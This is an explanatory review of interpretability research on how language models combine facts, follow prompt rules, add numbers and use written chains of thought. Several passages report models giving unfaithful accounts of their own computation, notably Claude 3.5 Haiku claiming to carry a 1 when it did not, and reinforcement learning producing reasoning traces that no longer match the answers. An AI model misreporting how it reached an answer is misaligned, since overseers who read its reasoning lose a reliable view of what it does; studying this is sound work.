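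To test their explanation, Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer and put it back into an earlier one, so the model could process it again. For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position in the text, some pair of layers produced the right answer. This fits the explanation, but some of the corrections may be luck, because a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs and one success was enough to count as a correction. Biran and colleagues say that this isn't yet a practical method, because only some pairs of layers work.

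### What later studies report

Newer models still often fail to combine facts they know. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the compositionality gap, which is how often a model gets the combined question wrong when it gets each part right. On four tasks with 100 examples each, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model they tested, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. Most of the drop came at the smaller sizes, and the gap did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

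Reasoning models, which write out intermediate text before they answer, had smaller gaps. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. But Khandelwal and Pavlick allowed the reasoning models up to 2,000 tokens of intermediate text, where a model could write down the bridge entity. The reasoning models' smaller gaps are therefore not evidence that they take more steps internally.

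Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked inside Llama 3 3B on questions that it answered correctly. They applied the model's final conversion from vectors to words at every layer, a method known as the logit lens, and checked whether the intermediate result appeared. It almost always appeared when the model had to give the opposite of an English word in Spanish. For "bogus", the intermediate result is "authentic" and the answer is "auténtico". When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared. Overall, the trace of the intermediate result was either very weak or clear in 82% of the examples.

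The trace of the intermediate result was weakest in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the representation of the question's input closely approximated the representation of the answer. How well this approximation worked accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks. The intermediate result is less necessary when a model can reach the answer so simply. Stronger traces were only weakly associated with higher accuracy, so Llama seems able to find correct answers either through the intermediate result or directly.

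Even without a trace, the model might take the step by representing a director in a form that the logit lens can't read. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with Patchscopes, and they report that an intervention also supports their distinction. Their results suggest that the Dallas case may be typical in that similar-looking questions can lead a model to use an intermediate step, a direct association, or perhaps both.

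The order of the steps becomes less clear when a question combines more than two facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B with questions of up to four hops. Llama answered 59% of the two-hop questions correctly when it knew both facts, but only 41% of the four-hop questions when it knew all four. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had also found. On four-hop questions that Llama got right, the final answer appeared before the first bridge entity, at layer 4.2 on average compared with layer 5.6.

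A strict step-by-step procedure can't produce the answer before the first intermediate result. Liu and colleagues propose instead that early layers recall many related facts at once, including likely answers, and that later layers select from them. The averages for GPT-J are less striking, with the first bridge entity appearing at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5 on four-hop questions. Patchscopes can also produce spurious matches in early layers, although the team filtered its results and found the same order in Llama. The order in which results can be decoded is only indirect evidence of the order in which the model computes them, because the information may exist earlier in a form that the method misses.

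Training a model on invented facts provides a cleaner test, because no text outside the experiment can link them to each other or to real facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with models that included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. After learning two invented facts, the models could not combine them without writing out the intermediate step, so knowing both facts isn't enough. They could combine an invented fact with a real one without writing out the step, which is good behavioural evidence that models can combine facts internally.

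In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer, small enough to study closely, on random facts about abstract symbols. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some in two-hop questions. The model answered new two-hop questions correctly if the second fact had appeared in a two-hop question during training, even when the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy remained near chance.

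The researchers found the representation of the bridge entity at layer 5 and replaced it with a representation of the same entity from an unrelated fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong, but later the replacement left the answer unchanged. The model had therefore learned a common representation of the entity that the second hop could use regardless of which fact it came from. Replacing the representation with random noise disrupted the answer, so the model did depend on it.

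The second hop failed for a different reason. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact themselves, which they never learned to do for facts that appeared only on their own in training. When Zhang and colleagues gave the bottom four and top four layers the same weights and ran the text through them twice, the model generalised to all four kinds of two-hop question. This supports the idea behind Biran and colleagues' experiment, in which models often did better when earlier layers processed a hidden state again.

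This is the strongest evidence so far that a model internally carries out something close to a whole procedure, because it includes an identified intermediate value, a known use for it, and an explanation of when the second step fails. But the model was trained only on random facts about symbols, so it lacks the many familiar associations that a commercial model could use instead of working through the steps.

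Another way to exclude recall is to put all the facts in the prompt. In a test described in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives three people's birth years and states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them. The model must then say when one of the second group was born. For example, if Bea was born in 1962 and Dan was born in the same year as Bea, when was Dan born? Guessing one of the three years is right a third of the time. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably do better, and changing the wording or the format of the answer didn't help. Models of this size showed only the first signs of the ability. This result doesn't contradict the Dallas case, because leading models train on far more text and then receive further training, but it suggests that models don't acquire two-hop reasoning automatically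 once they can recall single facts.

None of these studies examines the internals of a commercial model released in 2026, so we can't tell from them whether the newest models use fewer shortcuts or have just learned more facts and had more training in combining them.

### Rules of logic and rules in the prompt

Logic problems provide all the facts a model needs, but the model's beliefs can still interfere with its reasoning. "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the first two sentences. A model that relies on what it knows about roses would wrongly accept the argument. If researchers find a circuit using neutral or made-up words, they therefore need to test it on familiar content too, including cases where logic and belief conflict.

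*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) cites several circuit studies of logical inference, including Kim, Valentino and Freitas on syllogisms and Hong and colleagues on propositional problems. It describes this work as evidence for modular sub-circuits, in which separate groups of components handle separate parts of the inference.

Their own experiment uses a rule introduced in the prompt: "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The prompt also contains eight worked examples and ends with a new number. A natural two-step procedure is to test the number and then choose the word. But under this rule, "true" always goes with "dog", so an ordinary swap can't show whether a layer carries the result of the test or the word that follows from it.

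Thavarasa and Sukumar solve this problem with a second rule that swaps the two words, so that numbers greater than 5 lead to "cat". Suppose the base run uses the original rule with the number 8 and answers "dog". The researchers copy the hidden state at the end of another prompt into this run, at one layer at a time. What happens next depends on what that layer carries:

| Prompt that supplies the hidden state | Its own answer | New answer if the layer carries "true" or "false" | New answer if the layer carries the word |
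|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, number 3 | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 8 | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | dog | cat | dog |

In Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, hidden states from layers 20 to 22 almost always produced the answers in the third column, and those from layer 23 onwards produced the answers in the fourth. The model therefore seems to hold the result of the test before it selects the word. Around layers 14 and 15, changing the hidden state at the number's position had the largest effect, which disappeared by layer 20.

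The result generalizes well. The researchers tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B in six languages, including Tamil and Sinhala, and 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language met a strict criterion set in advance. Qwen3-8B in Tamil narrowly missed it. In Gemma-3-4B, the pattern also appeared with other answer words and with a rule with three possible outputs. Using a simpler version of the swap, the researchers found a similar stage for other tests, such as whether a letter is a vowel.

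The layers might still carry the number 3 rather than the result "false", with the comparison coming later. To test this, we could take a prompt whose rule says "greater than 3" and whose number is 4, and copy its hidden state into a run with the original rule. The model should answer "dog" if the layer carries "true", but "cat" if it carries the number 4. Thavarasa and Sukumar point out that this test would settle the question, but they did not run it. They did find a single direction in the activations that separates true from false. Changing only that direction produced 67% of the full effect, compared with 3% for a random direction, which makes it more likely that the layers carry the result.

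They had much less success with the second step. Using a simplified form of distributed alignment search, they looked for a part of the hidden state that controls which of the two words the model chooses. In all three models, they found a part that switched the choice between "dog" and "cat" with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on new items. On prompts with "fox" and "owl", the same part worked in at most 1.3% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, it still worked for "dog" and "cat" in Tamil and Chinese prompts, so it seems to be tied to those two words and not to the language of the rule.

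A general procedure for choosing an output should work for any pair of words. Without the additional test on "fox" and "owl", the perfect score would have suggested that the researchers had found one. The failure on that pair doesn't prove that the models lack a general procedure, because the researchers searched only certain places and only for linear structure.

On the scale of claims, the result of testing the number counts as a causally used intermediate value, across a fairly wide range of wordings. The evidence doesn't establish that the models carry out the whole procedure, because nobody has found a general second step or shown how the models compare the number with 5. The experiment also replaces the entire hidden state at one position, so it shows where the result is but doesn't identify the components that compute it. And because the rule linking 8 to "dog" is arbitrary, we don't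 know whether the mechanism would still work with a rule that conflicts with what the model has learned.

### Are there separate components for recall and reasoning?

The studies discussed so far look for particular steps. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models through Layer-wise Attention and Activation Analysis*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether a model uses different components to recall facts and to reason. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, then disabled the components that were more active on one type.

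Disabling the recall components reduced accuracy on recall by 15% and on reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components reduced accuracy on reasoning by 14% and on recall by 3%. Disabling the same number of random components reduced accuracy on both by 2%. This pattern is better evidence of specialisation than a drop on only one type of question, because it's harder to explain as general damage to the model.

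But the effects are small. If the figures are percentage points, a drop of 15% on 30 questions is only four or five questions. The model also kept most of its ability in both cases, so it must use other components for both tasks. The two types of question also differ in other ways. A typical recall question is "What is the capital of France?" One of the reasoning questions states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The second prompt already contains the answer, so the components might specialise in copying from the text rather than in reasoning.

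Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers mostly support recall and deeper layers reasoning, but their results fit this poorly. Of the 28 layers, those that consistently specialised in reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, and those that consistently specialised in recall included 17, 19 and 25. They also say in the paper's summary that the same pattern holds for Llama 3 and Mistral models, but the experiments they describe use only Qwen, and they list Llama and Mistral as future work in the conclusion.

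Even a clean separation would not show which procedure a model follows. The same "reasoning" components could work out that Dallas is in Texas before naming the state's capital, or they could combine several weak associations that all point to Austin.

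## When a model adds two numbers, does it run an addition procedure?

A model that adds two numbers could also be either following definite steps or combining several weak associations that happen to agree. Addition is easier to study than state capitals because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can test a model on all of them. They can also compare how the model adds with the procedure taught in school. Three groups have proposed detailed accounts of how language models add, and none of the accounts includes carrying a 1.

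### From 36 + 59 to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found parallel paths. In one, features for the rough size of the numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. In another, features for the last digits activate a "6 and 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. A third path, of intermediate precision, also helps estimate the size. Together, the paths activate a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95, and the model answers "95".

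This method needs both the estimated size and the last digit. Many numbers end in 5, but 95 is the closest to the estimate of 92. As long as the estimate is off by less than 5, combining it with the last digit gives the right answer without carrying a 1. If the estimate were 89, the same method would give 85.

To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers drew operand plots, which are grids of 100 by 100 cells, one for each pair of numbers. Each cell shows how active the feature is at the "=" sign of that sum. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature for sums ending in 5 appears as thin diagonal lines ten cells apart, and the "6 and 9" feature appears as a regular pattern of isolated cells. The plot shows the feature's activity for all 10,000 sums, and a label such as "near 92" is only a person's summary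 of it. Researchers need the graph and interventions to determine how the feature affects later features.

The "6 and 9" feature works like an entry in a lookup table. The model needs such entries because a feature only adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. A feature that detects sums of 5, for example, must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. These sums contain the same four numbers, in the same positions, as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature must also be active for at least one of those, although neither makes 5. Features for particular pairs of digits provide an intermediate step that avoids this error. The constraint comes from the design of the model and the transcoder, so a model with a different design might not need these features.

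The researchers then reversed some of these features in Haiku. Reversing the features for a final 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would give a final 2, and the researchers warn against reading much into these answers. Reversing the features for rough size weakened the size path and did not affect the last-digit path.

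These results are evidence for two largely separate paths, but the answer 98 doesn't rule out a carry, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both produce one. A sharper test would replace the "6 and 9" feature with one for 1 and 2, which add to 3 without a carry. The answer should then be 83 if the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones column, or 93 if it comes from the size path.

The lookup features are also active in text that isn't written as a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 and 9" feature active in a list of academic references, just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the right year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The same feature was active in astronomical tables and in a column of costs. Memorising "36+59=95" would not explain the feature's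 activity in these texts.

### The model's own explanation

Lindsey's team also asked Haiku for the sum in a conversation, then asked how it had got the answer. The model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The team traced the answer 95 in this conversation too, and found the same kinds of features as before.

One part of the explanation is nearly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9. But in the graph this produces a final 5, not a 15 with a 1 to carry, and no feature adds 3, 5 and 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, while its circuits for adding formed separately during training, so its explanations don't have to match how it adds.

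This is the clearest known case of a model giving the right answer and describing the textbook method while using a different one. Grading both the answer and the explanation would not have revealed the mismatch. A carry could still be hidden in the parts of the computation that the graph doesn't explain, although the carry variable that Sutter and colleagues seemed to find in Llama-3.1-8B turned out to be an artefact. Haiku also wrote its explanation after the answer, so this case isn't evidence about reasoning that a model writes first and can then use.

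### A bag of heuristics

The idea that models add by combining simple rules is older than the Haiku study. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using problems with the four basic operations and numbers up to 300. To locate the circuit, they replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem. In Llama3-8B, addition needed only six attention heads, which bring information about the numbers and the operator to the final position. MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer.

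The researchers measured circuit faithfulness as

F = (C − E) / (M − E).

Here C is the score of the correct answer, relative to the highest score, when every component outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation. M is the same quantity for the full model, and E is the same quantity when all components are fixed at their averages. For example, if E is 0.2 and M is 1, a circuit with C = 0.968 has a faithfulness of 0.96. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 for Llama3-8B across the four operations, which means that the circuits preserve most of the support for the correct answer, not that they get 96% of problems right.

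In the later MLPs, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when both numbers are the same. For 36 + 59, such rules might include "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum is between 90 and 100", each of which adds a little to the score of 95.

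Nikankin's team matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. This figure may be too high, because a neuron counted as a match if the prompts that most activated it overlapped with the rule's prompts by 60%. A rule such as "the first number is even" covers half of all prompts, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with it by about 50% by chance.

The ablations are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy didn't drop further partly because each answer relies on several rules. In a second experiment, the researchers chose neurons separately for each problem. Switching off neurons whose rules applied to the problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number whose rules didn't. In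 Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memory of whole sums. Llama3-8B's errors don't come from a lack of matching heuristics. The problems it got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics, on average, than those it got right, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

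### A helix and a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and concluded that these models do use an algorithm. They started from how the models represent numbers. In their account, nine quantities describe a number a: its size, and a pair of coordinates on each of four circles, on which one full turn corresponds to 2, 5, 10 or 100. In symbols,

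B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100],

and multiplying B(a) by a fitted matrix gives an approximation of the model's activations. With one circle, this shape would be a helix, like a coiled spring, and the researchers call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, as the Clock algorithm does in small networks. For 36 + 59, this gives:

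| Full turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circle for 100 would be enough if the angles were exact, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. On the circle for 10, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, but 85 and 95 are in the same place. Using several circles protects the answer against small errors. Adding positions along a straight line would be more vulnerable to them. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's representations of numbers, yet adding along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% of them right.

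To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran the model on one sum and replaced the activations for the first number with the helix for another number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the real activations, so the nine quantities recovered about 86% of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing all the activations.

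In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. The researchers approximated the inputs to the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, using periodic functions with the same four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with these approximations, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

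How the MLPs turn two helices into one remains unexplained. Adding angles could rely on the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the model. They therefore have good evidence for the intermediate results but not for the multiplication of coordinates, which distinguishes the Clock algorithm from the rival Pizza algorithm. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum also fits less well, and they think this model probably adds in a modified way.

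When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. A forgotten carry would make the answer ten too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and answers that were ten too low were not significantly associated with such sums. The researchers instead attribute the errors to the step that converts the helix into an answer. The neurons involved boost numbers ten apart, so 85 and 105 get some support along with 95, and the model is slightly biased toward smaller numbers. Haiku's paths would produce the same kind of error if the size estimate were too far off.

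### How far do the accounts disagree?

| | Bag of heuristics | Helix and Clock | Connected heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Unit of analysis | Neurons | Number representations, then neurons | Transcoder features |
| Main model | Llama3-8B | GPT-J | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Main causal evidence | Removing the relevant neurons ruins the answer | Inserting a fitted helix changes the answer | Reversing one path leaves the other mostly intact |
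| Main gap | How the rules depend on one another | How two helices become one | What the transcoder fails to capture |

The first two accounts, which both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, largely describe the same computation, even though one describes it as "no algorithm" and the other as a "Clock algorithm". The circle for 10 provides the last digit, as do the rules about final digits and Haiku's "6 and 9" feature. The circle for 100 and the straight line provide the size, as do the rules about ranges. A neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 looks like a separate rule if we study it alone, but like a reading from a circle if we study it with the neurons for the other digits. Ameisen and colleagues likewise regard their features as high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock method.

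One real disagreement is about how much the helix explains. Some rules in the bag use remainders after division by 3, 7 and 13, which the four circles don't represent. Haiku's features for sums that begin with 9 don't fit either, which Ameisen's team takes as a sign that the helix is only an approximation. The helix also explained GPT-J's activations less well in some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. But Ameisen's team admits that some of the less important features in its own analysis may be artefacts of a representation that is really periodic.

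The accounts also differ on whether the steps are ordered. Nikankin's team describes an unordered combination of rules. In the Haiku graph, the last digit and the size come first, and the complete sum appears only in the final layers. These ordered steps make it a procedure, although not the one taught in school. Ameisen's team also examined the weights between features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, and found that most of the connections made sense given the operand plots. The evidence that the intermediate results affect the answer is good for the sum they traced and weaker for the rest.

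### What would happen with longer numbers?

All three accounts are about small numbers, and the newest model studied is from October 2024. We therefore can't infer from them how current models add long numbers, but they suggest different things to look for.

The school procedure repeats the same step in every column, so a model that followed it should lose accuracy only gradually on longer sums, as small errors add up. A model that relies on a bag of heuristics instead uses rules that cover the ranges reinforced in training, so its accuracy should drop on sizes that are rare in the training data, even if it gets almost all small sums right.

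The helix predicts more specific errors. Circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 determine only the last two digits, so the higher digits have to come from the straight line or from further circles. If the model used neither, we would expect its answers to be wrong by a multiple of 100. The main direction in GPT-J's number representations also jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

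Haiku's paths suggest a third pattern, in which the middle digits go wrong first unless the model has other paths for them. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a rough estimate is enough for the first few digits.

In the available tests, accuracy seems to depend on the model and the range of numbers. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, which used numbers up to 99, but only 23% in those of Nikankin and colleagues, which used numbers up to 300. This comparison exaggerates the effect of number size, because Kantamneni and Tegmark's prompt included an instruction to output only a number, which improved accuracy. Llama3-8B got 97% right in the harder test, so three-digit numbers alone don't prevent a model of this kind from adding accurately.

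Numbers above 999 pose a different problem. Llama3-8B treats each number up to 999 as a single token and splits longer ones into pieces. If a model adds 412,736 and 305,659 in three-digit pieces, the first pieces add up to 717, but the last ones add up to 1,395, so the answer has to begin with 718. The model writes from left to right, so it needs this carry before it writes the last three digits. A perfect method for adding numbers up to 999 would not supply the carry. Models that read one digit at a time, such as Gemma-2-9B, also need a way to combine digits, and both Nikankin's and Kantamneni's teams expect that such models may use different methods.

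### Is a collection of heuristics reasoning?

Højer (2025) argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that "reasoning" is the wrong word for what language models do. Definitions of reasoning usually require logical and systematic thinking, whereas a language model is a Markov kernel, a rule that takes a text of limited length and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts these probabilities to match existing text and doesn't enforce logic. When the outputs look logical, the model has learned regularities that may not hold in other cases. Højer prefers to call what the models do "inference", in the statistical sense.

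Højer also proposes measuring how stable a model's predictions are when a prompt changes in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. Suppose a model gives 95 a probability of 0.9 for 36 + 59 and 0.8 for 59 + 36, with the remaining probability on 85 both times. The distance between the two predictions is then 0.1. It would be 0 if the order of the numbers didn't affect the model's predictions.

This measure is useful, but the Markov description can't show whether a model runs an addition procedure. A program that carries digits correctly and prints the answer one token at a time also assigns probabilities to next tokens. Like a perfect test score, the description fits any procedure that gives the same outputs.

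Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, but about a different activity, in which models write out intermediate steps, test them and revise them. In their view, imitating a person who thinks out loud can be a form of reasoning because it solves problems, even if it is brittle and lacks common sense. They don't extend this to earlier models that only predict text. On their account, a model that wrote out a sum column by column might be reasoning, but it is unclear whether the parallel paths behind Haiku's immediate "95" would count.

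A third position separates thinking from reasoning. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that language models would be rational if they thought, that they would not be rational if they thought, and that they therefore don't think. In *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager reject the first premise, because someone who makes a bad inference is still thinking. They suggest that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association, moving from one thought to another without inferring the second from the first.

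How this applies to addition depends on the theory of inference. On one theory that Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, inference requires a rule that responds to the form of a thought, whatever its content. Carrying looks like such a rule because it works in any column, while a link from "6 and 9" to "ends in 5" looks more like an association. On this theory, a system can have a rule and often fail to follow it, so mistakes alone don't show that the rule is missing. But on Cameron Buckner's theory, inference is itself a refined kind of association that sorts new cases by their similarity to old ones, which makes the contrast between rules and associations much less sharp.

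People use heuristics too. Most adults remember that 6 + 9 makes 15 and don't count it out, and many would work out 36 + 59 by adding 36 and 60 and then subtracting 1. Psychologists have documented many mental shortcuts, and we don't usually conclude that people who use them can't reason. Using heuristics therefore doesn't rule out reasoning, but this doesn't show that models are like people in the respect that matters here. Someone who knows the school procedure can fall back on it when the numbers get too long for shortcuts, and whether a model can do the same is a separate question.

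Much of the dispute is therefore about the definition of reasoning. Højer and Kempt and Lavie could agree on every activation in Haiku and still disagree about whether to call the process reasoning. The empirical question is where the method stops working, and we can test that without settling the definition. For example, 499,996 + 500,001 is 999,997, while 499,996 + 500,007 is 1,000,003. The two sums are almost the same size, but every digit before the last changes. A model that carries reliably should handle both as well as it handles other six-digit sums, whereas one that combines a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit should often give an answer on the wrong side of a million.

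## Does a model's written reasoning show the procedure it used?

A chain of thought comes before the answer, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its false account of carrying a 1 afterward. The model takes each token it has written as input, so the text can affect its answer. Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, often tens of thousands of tokens for a single problem.

Suppose a puzzle states that x = 51 and y = 2x − 21, and asks for 3y − 79. A model that answers immediately has to calculate y = 81 and then 3y − 79 = 164 in one pass through its layers. A model that first writes "y = 81" can use that value from the text to do the rest in later passes. The procedure is then spread over many passes, but an attribution graph covers only one output token, so the graph for 164 might show the model tripling 81 but not how it got 81.

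Researchers can also intervene on the text. If they change the written 81 to 80 and let the model continue, a model that uses the written value should answer 161. That result would show that the model used the written value to reach its answer, but not how it got from 51 to 81. That step happened inside the network and may have involved the kind of heuristics that Haiku uses for addition. A model can therefore follow a procedure from one line to the next while using a different method to compute each line.

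Discussions of written reasoning often run together three claims:

- The text helps, meaning that the model answers more accurately when it writes something first.
- The answer depends on the content of the text, so changing the content can change the answer.
- The text describes the computation that produced the answer. Only then is the chain of thought faithful.

A model could benefit from text whose content is irrelevant. Its answer could also depend on a number in the text even if the text falsely explains where that number came from.

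### Text that helps without meaning anything

The simplest way to test whether a model benefits from the content of its written reasoning or just from writing more text is to replace the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. When Lanham and colleagues tried this on commercial models in 2023, the dots didn't help. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that small transformers could learn to use the dots, but only when trained on worked examples whose parts could be computed in parallel. When they mixed dots with reasoning adapted to each problem, the dots didn't help on the longer problems.

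Larger models have since started to benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted filler between question and answer for two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On puzzles like the one about x and y, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. Counting sequences worked about as well as dots, while scrambled sequences worked less well.

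Dots help because the model runs through all its layers at each one and can use information from the question and earlier dots, which gives it more room for parallel work. But the number of layers still limits the longest possible chain of dependent steps, because a dot is the same whatever the model has computed and so can't carry a result from the last layer to the first layer at the next position. Writing out a result, such as 81, makes it available to that first layer, so each written result can extend the chain.

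Brauer and colleagues looked for intermediate values with the logit lens, which converts hidden states into words. When DeepSeek wrote out its working, each value became readable just before the position where the model wrote it. With dots in place of the working, the same values were spread along the row of dots, in the order they form across the layers when the model answers at once. In this experiment, the written steps therefore seem to follow the computation, at least in when each value appears.

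The researchers also swapped the stored states at the dots between questions with the same arithmetic but different values of y. This changed the answer in 34.7% of 409 pairs, but produced the exact answer expected from the other y in only 6.4%, which would be very low as an interchange intervention accuracy. Still, the expected answer rose from about 236th place to 15th among the model's candidates, so the dots carried some of the relevant information. The model could still read the original question, which may be why few answers switched completely.

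Reasoning text can also help a model when its content is wrong. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included traces of A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance left. Each trace lists the cells and these distances, so a program can check every operation. For a second set of models, the researchers gave each maze the trace of an unrelated maze but kept the correct path as the answer.

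The model trained only on paths solved 10.0% of new mazes of the kind it had trained on. The model trained on the correct traces solved 79.9%, and the one trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, even though it never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given. In another pair of models, tested on cave-like mazes from a generator they hadn't seen, the one trained on swapped traces solved 95.4% and the one trained on correct traces solved 62.1%.

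So traces can help without being about the problem. Models trained on correct traces may still have used theirs, because they are different networks and may have learned to use the text differently. On mazes of a familiar type, 97.7% of one such model's correct solutions came with a completely valid trace, which suggests that it usually carried out the search it wrote down. On the longest problems in a separate test, the share fell to 51.8%. This measure is strict, since one illegal operation among thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid, even if the model otherwise searched properly.

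Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers but doesn't require the written reasoning to be accurate, widened the gap between correct answers and valid traces. One model's accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages models to write faithful reasoning.

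### How much does the answer depend on each step?

Models outside the laboratory write in ordinary language, where nobody can check every operation. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, instead measured how much each written step affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately after it, and recorded the probability of the answer it had given after its full reasoning. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. If N is the effect of the step with intact context and S its effect with altered context, the score is

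True-Thinking Score = ½(|N| + |S|).

For example, suppose the original step gives the answer a probability of 0.98 and the altered step gives it 0.96, so N is 0.02. The probabilities might fall to 0.30 and 0.10 when the earlier numbers are altered, so S is 0.20. The score is 0.11. Using both conditions identifies steps that look unnecessary only because the earlier text already contains the same information.

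The researchers call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On a set of competition-style maths problems, such steps made up nearly 60% of the reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

"Decorative" is too strong for some of these steps. Early in a solution, the model may be unlikely to reach the right answer whether or not the current step is correct, so a step that sets up the whole solution could score close to zero. Later steps did score higher on average. The successful pruning partly addresses this problem, but the remaining steps may repeat results from the ones the researchers removed. The figures support the narrower conclusion that a reader can't assume the final answer depends on any given line.

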